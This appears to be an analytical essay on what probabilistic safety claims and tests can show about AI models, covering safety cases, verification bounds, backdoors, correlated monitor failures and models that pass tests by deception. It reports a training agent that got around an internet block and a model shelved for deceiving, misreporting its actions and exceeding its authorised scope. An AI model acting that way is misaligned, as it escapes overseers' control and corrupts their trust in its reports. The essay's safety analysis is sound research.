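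Rejecting models that fail a test only selects among models that training would have produced anyway, but training models to pass the test changes which models training produces, so the pass rates measured beforehand no longer apply.

### When retraining does not help

The 50 percent figure is calculated as if each run had an independent 10 percent chance of success. In practice, the same people design all the runs, using similar data and methods. Chang and colleagues found that small language models trained with the same recipe but different seeds failed on many of the same jailbreaks, so runs may well share deeper flaws too.

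Suppose instead that the runs succeed or fail together, with a 10 percent chance that the developers' approach always produces aligned models and a 90 percent chance that it never does. If they retrain until a model passes the test, they will get one in either case, and the probability that it is aligned is 10 percent, the same as without the test.

Developers can do better by counting how many models failed before one passed. A model that passes on the first attempt has a 50 percent chance of being aligned. That chance falls to 10 percent for a model that passes after one failure, and to 1.2 percent after two. Each failure is evidence against the approach itself, so developers who suspect that their runs are alike should change the approach instead of repeating it.

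Real cases presumably lie between these extremes, with some approaches working and others not. Failures are then useful for learning which approaches to abandon as well as for filtering.

The figures also depend on a good test and a reasonable base rate. If 1 percent of models are aligned and aligned models are only twice as likely to pass, an accepted model has about a 2 percent chance of being aligned, even when the runs are independent. Passing seven such tests would raise that chance to about 56 percent, but only if misaligned models pass or fail each test independently. This may not hold, because a model that can pass one test by deception may be able to pass the others the same way.

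### Is rejecting failures a milder form of training?

Some critics say that selecting on a test and training on it differ only in degree. Developers look at how earlier models scored and adjust their next approach, and over many rounds this adjustment also optimizes for the test. Defenders of the distinction accept that developers can overfit to a test they use for selection, but say this is much less of a problem in practice than overfitting to the training objective.

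Training against the test can also work better than rejecting the models that fail it. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a passing model is aligned are the odds before the test times the ratio of the aligned models' pass rate to the misaligned models' pass rate. Training against the test can change both factors. It may teach misaligned models to pass, which makes the test less informative, but it may also steer more models toward alignment, especially early in training, when a model is too weak to fake the right answers. If it raised the share of aligned models from 10 to 40 percent, and aligned models were then twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones, a passing model would be aligned with probability 57 percent, compared with 50 percent from rejecting failures. If it raised the share only to 20 percent, with the same ratio of pass rates, the probability would be 33 percent.

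Developers cannot work out these numbers from the test results, because a high pass rate could mean that the models are aligned or only that they have learned to pass. To tell which, they would need a second test that they kept out of training.

Cost also affects the choice. In the original example, 82 percent of models fail the test, so a developer who can afford only one training run will probably get one that fails. A model that has failed is aligned with probability 1.2 percent, and she gains nothing from the test if she deploys the model anyway.

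## What do probabilistic safety claims about AI systems say about the deployed model?

Suppose a developer claims that its new AI system has a less than 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe. Like the ε of a private training procedure, this probability describes a range of possibilities, which could be the models training might have produced, the situations the finished model might meet, or the ways its assessors might be wrong about it.

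### What can vary

If the number is about training runs, 1 run in 10,000 produces a model that will cause a catastrophe, and the rest produce harmless ones. The lottery procedure has the same structure. The risk does not grow with use, because a harmless model stays harmless. The developer can reduce the risk by examining the trained model.

If the probability in a safety claim refers to the situations a model encounters, every training run may produce the same kind of model. That model would cause a catastrophe in 1 year of use out of 10,000, when it meets an unusual combination of circumstances. The risk grows with use, and a safe first year is no reason to think the second will be safer. The developer can lower the risk by restricting where and how people use the model.

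The number can also express the assessors' uncertainty. In that case, the model is either dangerous or not, and the experts who studied it think there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that they have misjudged it. Better evidence could raise or lower this number. If their method is flawed, they may have misjudged every other model they assessed with it.

The table shows what follows from the same 1 in 10,000 figure in each case. It assumes that a dangerous model causes its catastrophe in the first year, that developers trained the 1,000 models separately, and that the assessors used the same method for all of them.

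| What varies | One model used for ten years | 1,000 models in their first year | What lowers the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| The training run | 1 in 10,000 | 10 percent chance of a catastrophe, almost always from one model | Testing each model before release |
| The situations | 1 in 1,000 | 10 percent chance of a catastrophe, almost always from one model | Restricting use |
| Whether the assessors are right | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 chance that all the models are dangerous | Better evidence about the method |

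A regulator who approves many systems should care a great deal which row applies. In the last row, she will almost certainly see no catastrophe, but if she does see one, every system she approved has the problem.

Once a training run is over, the failure rate across runs becomes a measure of an assessor's uncertainty about that run. If she knows only that 1 run in 10,000 goes wrong, she should assign a 1 in 10,000 chance that this one did. She can't keep that number after testing the model, just as the woman in the survey couldn't keep her (0.1, 0.01) guarantee after learning that the survey had used its ε = 5 branch.

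### What safety cases promise

A safety case is a structured argument, with supporting evidence, that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. The British nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965 in response to the Windscale fire of 1957 (Habli, Hawkins et al., 2025, *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*). Proposals to use them for frontier AI followed in 2024.

In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) ask developers to show that "the probability that the AI systems cause a catastrophe during a deployment window" is below a threshold such as 0.1 percent. This is a claim about one system over a fixed period, and extending the period requires a new assessment. If the 0.1 percent comes from uncertainty about which situations will arise, the total risk over ten windows is about 1 percent. If it comes from doubt about whether the system is dangerous at all,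 the total could stay at 0.1 percent.

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) gives a much stricter sample objective, under which a system poses an unacceptable risk if its chance of causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths is at least 1 in 10 million per year. Operating experience alone could not realistically show that a system meets this objective. After t years without such an event, an assessor can be 95 percent confident only that the rate is below about 3/t per year, so she would need about 30 million years without one.

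The number therefore has to come from an argument. In the sample case that Buhl and colleagues sketch, the argument is that the system is not capable enough to cause serious harm even if it tries. If that is right, the risk is negligible in every situation. If the assessors think there is a 1 percent chance that it is wrong, they would have to show that the yearly risk would still be below 1 in 100,000 if it were wrong to meet the objective, which is hard to do for a system they have misunderstood. The number then mostly reflects the assessors' uncertainty about the argument, and Buhl and colleagues ask developers to state how confident they are in each claim.

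This kind of argument also doesn't require averaging over the situations a model will face. Habli and colleagues observe that safety cases for frontier AI assess what a model can do in isolation from any specific place of deployment, and nobody can average over situations without knowing what they are. Clymer and colleagues' version of the argument is that the system could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting, which is a worst-case claim, like the guarantee of pure differential privacy.

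In 2024 Anthropic published sketches of safety cases for models more capable than those that existed then. It thought a mathematical guarantee of real-world safety was probably infeasible, but wanted a checkable argument that ideally gives "a bound on the probability of catastrophe from training or deploying an AI system". It gave no figures because different research results could justify very different levels of confidence.

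Deployment concerns a model that already exists, but training can do harm before there is a finished model to test. On 20 September 2026, an agent that OpenAI was training got around a block on internet access and used a public chatbot. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, a monitoring system alerted OpenAI after 15 minutes, and OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours later. A bound on the risk from a training run, stated before the run starts, is an ex ante guarantee and has to cover every model that might emerge along the way. The targets of Clymer, Buhl and their colleagues instead apply to a system that a developer already has.

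### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, argue that tests alone cannot justify high confidence in a dangerous system. They propose that developers equip such systems with a quantitative guarantee made from three parts:

- **A world model** describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings.
- **A safety specification** describes which effects are acceptable.
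- **A verifier** proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or bounds the probability that it does not.

Dalrymple and colleagues formally define the system as a fixed policy, a rule that gives a probability for each possible action after any history of observations and earlier actions. The verifier takes this policy and the world model as inputs. The definition does not include the training procedure, and they state that their approach makes no assumption about how the developer produced the system. A proof of this kind would be an ex post guarantee. If training happened to produce a bad model, the verifier should fail to certify it, whereas DP-SGD has the same ε however the run turns out.

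The remaining probability comes from the policy's random choices, chance events in the world model, and doubt about the world model itself. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple way to calculate the effect of that doubt. Suppose people have reason to believe that the world model is wrong with probability at most 1 in a million at each step. If a verifier proves that a policy meets its specification for 10,000 steps, the policy will do so in the real world with probability at least 0.999999^10,000, or about 99 percent. The proof is certain, so the remaining 1 percent comes only from doubt about the world model.

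One objection is that the world is too complicated to model accurately. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every strategy for making AI safe depends on beliefs about the world, and that a world model at least makes those beliefs explicit. This is a fair reply, but if nobody can say how often the model is wrong, both the 1 in a million and the 99 percent in the example are guesses.

### A bound for each action

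Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) acknowledge in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* that it remains an open question whether anyone can carry out this research program. They work on a narrower problem. For each action an AI system proposes, they want software to calculate an upper bound on the probability that the action causes harm in that context, and to block the action if the bound is too high.

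The problem has been compared to a committee of wise people, each with a different theory of how the world works. One theory is right, but nobody knows which. If the data fit all the theories equally well, the only safe estimate is the highest probability of harm that any member predicts. Usually the data fit some theories much better than others, so the program can ignore theories that have become very improbable.

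The method starts with a prior probability for each theory and updates it by Bayes' rule as data arrive. It then ranks the theories by probability, highest first, and keeps each one whose probability is at least α times the combined probability of itself and all the theories ranked above it. The bound is the highest probability of harm among the kept theories. Bengio and colleagues prove that if α is less than β times the prior probability of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − β the bound holds for every action, in every context, at every time.

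The proof uses the fact that the true theory generated the data, so 1 divided by that theory's current probability does not increase on average. By a form of Markov's inequality that covers all times at once, the chance that this probability ever falls below β times its prior value is at most β. If it never falls that low, it stays above α, and the program never drops the true theory.

Suppose three theories started out equally probable. The table shows each theory's current probability and the chance of harm it gives for a proposed action.

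| Theory | Current probability | Chance of harm |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 0.01% |
| B | 9.9% | 0.1% |
| C | 0.1% | 40% |

The average chance of harm is about 0.06 percent. With β = 5 percent, α can be just under 0.017, which excludes theory C and gives a bound of 0.1 percent. With β = 0.1 percent, α has to be below 0.00033, which keeps theory C and raises the bound to 40 percent. Reducing β had little effect on the PAC-Bayes bounds, where it appears inside a logarithm, but here it can change whether an action is allowed or blocked.

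This bound limits the risk of harm in one situation, using theories that express uncertainty about the world. β allows for unlucky data sequences that the true theory could have generated. The bound requires the true theory to be among the theories considered from the start.

Bengio and colleagues tried the method in a toy environment with 10 possible actions and 1,024 equally probable rules for how the actions pay off. An action with too high a payoff causes an explosion that ends the episode. With so many rules, β = 5 percent requires α below 0.00005. The program blocked almost every action when α was close to 0, but when α was close to 1 it blocked few and explosions were frequent.

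For larger values of α, the bound was at or above the true probability of harm much more often than the theorem guarantees. But most of these successes were on fairly harmless actions. For actions with a 50 percent chance of causing an explosion, the bound was usually too low. These dangerous actions were the cases the program was there for, and they were a relevant subset, like the readings from the crude instrument in Cox's experiment.

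The risk also adds up over a series of actions. Even a program that knew the true rule had many explosions when it allowed any action with a risk of up to 10 percent. If each action has a 10 percent risk, the chance of at least one explosion over the maximum of 25 actions is 93 percent.

Calculating the probabilities of the theories exactly is infeasible in realistic settings, so a neural network would have to estimate them. That network would itself come from one training run, so the safety mechanism would also depend on the randomness of training. Bengio and colleagues list the network's errors as an open problem, and ask how to ensure that the system proposing actions has not learned to exploit them.

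### Randomness that nobody designed

A privacy guarantee can cover every model that training might produce because the developer adds the noise and knows its distribution. The risk that a model is dangerous depends on the randomness that privacy accounting leaves out. The developer may know the distribution of the initial weights exactly, but nobody has a formula for how those weights, the order of the data and the rounding errors of a graphics processor combine to produce a model that deceives its users. She can set the privacy bound ε by choosing how much noise to add, but she has no similar way to set the share of dangerous models.

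She could estimate that share by training many models, but to show with 95 percent confidence that fewer than 1 run in 10,000 goes wrong, she would have to train about 30,000 and find all of them sound. One sound model shows, with the same confidence, only that fewer than 95 percent of runs go wrong.

Civil engineers can measure how often bridges fail because people have built a great many of them and can see when one falls down. Dalrymple and colleagues cite estimates that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that a better understanding of civil engineering later cut the failure rate to less than 0.4 percent per decade. A developer of frontier models usually sees only one large run. The repeated runs of small language models showed that failure rates vary with the seed, but a handful of runs per recipe can't reveal a defect that appears once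 in thousands of runs.

It is also unclear which runs she should count. If she treats her new model as one more draw from all the models her company has trained, past rates apply to it only if the differences between it and the earlier models don't matter. The new model is probably larger, and she trained it with different methods on different data. These differences are often the reason for worrying about it.

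The situations a model will face are also hard to describe with a known distribution, because people choose them. Differential privacy holds whatever an observer does with the output, but a model's failure rate depends on who uses it and how hard they try to make it fail. Clymer and colleagues point out that users may put more effort into finding jailbreaks than the evaluators did, in which case the failure rate measured in testing is too low.

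### Testing the model that came out

Suppose that 1 percent of training runs produce a defective model, which fails on 1 percent of requests, and that the rest produce models that never fail. Before any testing, the risk of failure on a single request is 1 in 10,000. The developer then tests the model on 300 requests, and it passes them all.

A defective model would pass all 300 tests with probability 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9 percent. By Bayes' rule, the probability that this model is defective falls from 1 percent to about 0.05 percent, and the risk on the next request falls from 1 in 10,000 to about 5 in a million.

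A failed test would have raised the risk to 1 in 100, because it would have shown that the model is defective. Failure happens in about 1 percent of cases, and the risk averaged over both results is still 1 in 10,000. Testing makes people safer only because the developer can decide not to deploy a model that fails.

In each row of the table, the risk before testing is 1 in 10,000. Whether it falls to 5 in a million after testing depends on how the defects are distributed across runs and requests.

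| How models fail | Risk per request after 300 clean tests |
|---|---|
| 1% of models fail on 1% of requests | 5 in a million |
| The same, but half of the defective models fail only on requests unlike the tests | 5 in 100,000 |
| The same, but all of the defective models fail only on requests unlike the tests | 1 in 10,000 |
| Every model fails on 1 request in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |

In the second row, more tests of the same kind would hardly help, because almost all the remaining risk comes from models that such tests cannot expose. A developer who doesn't know which row she is in can only claim, with 95 percent confidence, that the model fails on less than 1 percent of requests like the tests. This claim is weaker, but it needs no assumptions about training.

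A similar calculation applies to an example from Dalrymple and colleagues. They write that if a self-driving car covers a million miles without needing its test driver, its failure rate is probably less than one in a million miles. The claim is only probable because a car that failed once per million miles on average would still have a 37 percent chance of covering that distance without a failure. At 95 percent confidence, the upper limit on the failure rate is about three per million miles. This limit holds only while conditions stay the same, and Dalrymple and colleagues note that human drivers may drive more aggressively around these cars once they get used to them.

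The share of training runs that produce a defective model matters even when the deployed model passes every test. If that share were 50 percent instead of 1 percent, the same 300 clean tests would leave a 4.7 percent chance that the deployed model is defective and a risk of about 5 in 10,000 per request, nearly a hundred times the risk in the first row.

This supports a criticism in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) that safety cases for frontier AI rely mostly on tests of the finished model. In aerospace, according to the paper, systems are safe because engineers made decisions throughout development that reduce the chance of harm, and tests are only one part of the argument. In the calculation, good development decisions lower the share of defective models before testing starts. But the paper gives no way to measure that share for AI training, and without a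 measurement, careful development can only make a low share more plausible.

### What tests cannot reach

A deployed model may well fail on requests unlike those it was tested on. Dalrymple and colleagues recall that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT over several months, yet users got around its safety measures within a day of its release. Clymer and colleagues consider inputs that are too rare to turn up in an evaluation but common enough to occur in use. If a model fails on 1 request in a million, 100,000 random tests have a 90 percent chance of missing the failure. A service that answers 10 million requests a day would fail about ten times a day.

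Tests may systematically miss some failures. Someone who tampers with training can plant a backdoor, which makes the model misbehave when it encounters a hidden trigger. Dalrymple and colleagues cite work showing that a backdoor can be cryptographically hard to detect without knowing the trigger. They also worry that a model could recognize the test environment and behave well only there.

Bengio and colleagues describe the same limit. Suppose one theory is that the system avoids harm, and another is that it avoids having harm on record. As long as the recording works properly, both theories predict the same data, so no amount of data can change their relative probability from what people assigned beforehand. Their bound accounts for this by keeping both theories under consideration. If tampering with the records is harm under the true theory, the program can block an action that might lead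 to tampering before any has occurred.

Testing alone provides no equivalent guarantee. A clean test record does not show what share of models would behave differently outside the tests, and with advanced systems, people worry most about such models.

### Failures that strike together

Engineers often protect against rare failures by adding a second component. If two components fail independently, each with probability 1/n, both fail with probability 1/n². Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that the same reasoning could apply to several AI models that check inputs for malicious requests.

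Independence is hard to justify. Software reliability theory treats a program as a random draw from all the programs a development process could have produced, much as M(D) describes a trained model. Each input has a difficulty, the share of those programs that fail on it. The chance that one program fails on a random input is the average difficulty. The chance that two separately developed programs both fail on it is the average of the squared difficulty. If their failures were independent, this chance would be the square of the average difficulty. It is larger whenever some inputs are harder than others, and the excess equals the variance of the difficulty across inputs.

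Suppose two separately trained monitors each miss 1 percent of malicious requests. If every request is equally hard, 1 in 10,000 gets past both monitors. But if 2 percent of the requests are hard, and each monitor misses half of those and none of the others, 0.5 percent get past both, which is 50 times as many. Training the second monitor independently does not prevent this, because the same requests are hard for both. The jailbreaks that worked best on one small language model usually worked on another trained with the same recipe, so some inputs seem to be harder than others for real models.

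The AI system that Clymer and colleagues want developers to assess may include millions of instances of a single model. They all have the same weights, and therefore the same weaknesses. A request that reliably makes one copy fail will make the others fail too, and asking one copy to check another's work may add little.

The same risk to each user can therefore have very different consequences for a society. Suppose a million people use a system and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being harmed by some failure.

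| | Separate failures | One shared defect |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Each user has bad luck independently | 1% chance that the model has a defect that harms 1% of users |
| Average number of victims | 100 | 100 |
| Chance of any victims | Almost 100% | 1% |
| Chance of 1,000 or more victims | Practically 0 | 1% |

As with the uniform and lottery procedures, a single user has no reason to prefer either column. An insurer has reason to prefer the left column, because in the right one it may face 10,000 claims at once, and adding customers who use the same model doesn't spread the risk.

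The developer can fix a shared defect for everyone at once, but attackers can spread a way to exploit it just as quickly. Once one user publishes a jailbreak, a failure that was rare across random requests can become as common as attackers want.

The objective that Buhl and colleagues propose counts events with at least 1,000 deaths, so it takes shared defects into account. A target expressed as harm per request or per user would not reflect the difference between the two columns. Clymer and colleagues similarly recommend that regulators accept only much lower probabilities for larger disasters.

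### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI recently based a release decision on tests of one model. In late September 2026, it shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model had not met its standards, as Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*. In internal tests, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and did not always accurately disclose what it had done. It also tended to go beyond the tasks it was authorized to do without checking with the user. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation".

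The press accounts draw on a *Wall Street Journal* report and give no failure rates or estimate of how often OpenAI's training would produce such a model. OpenAI did not need that estimate, because a model that misreports its own actions in tests has shown that it can do so. A clean test record is harder to act on, because it is hard to interpret without knowing how defects are distributed.

The results give less evidence about why the model turned out this way. An unlucky draw may be the cause, but Jain described a trade-off that points to OpenAI's choices in training. According to Mint, the company had to choose between making the model more persistent with difficult tasks and making sure that it did nothing unsafe or unauthorized. The new model was less "lazy" than earlier ones and overstepped its limits more. If that trade-off is the cause, another run with the same settings and a new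 seed would probably produce a model with the same problem.

OpenAI does not seem to plan such a run. It intends to keep the "base architecture" and apply more reinforcement learning for future GPT-6 models, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures*. If this means that OpenAI will continue from the same pretrained weights, its next model will be a modified version of the one that failed and may inherit some of its weaknesses. If the additional training rewards good results on the tests that GPT-6.1 Astra failed, passing them will be weaker evidence that the next model is safe than it would have been for Astra.
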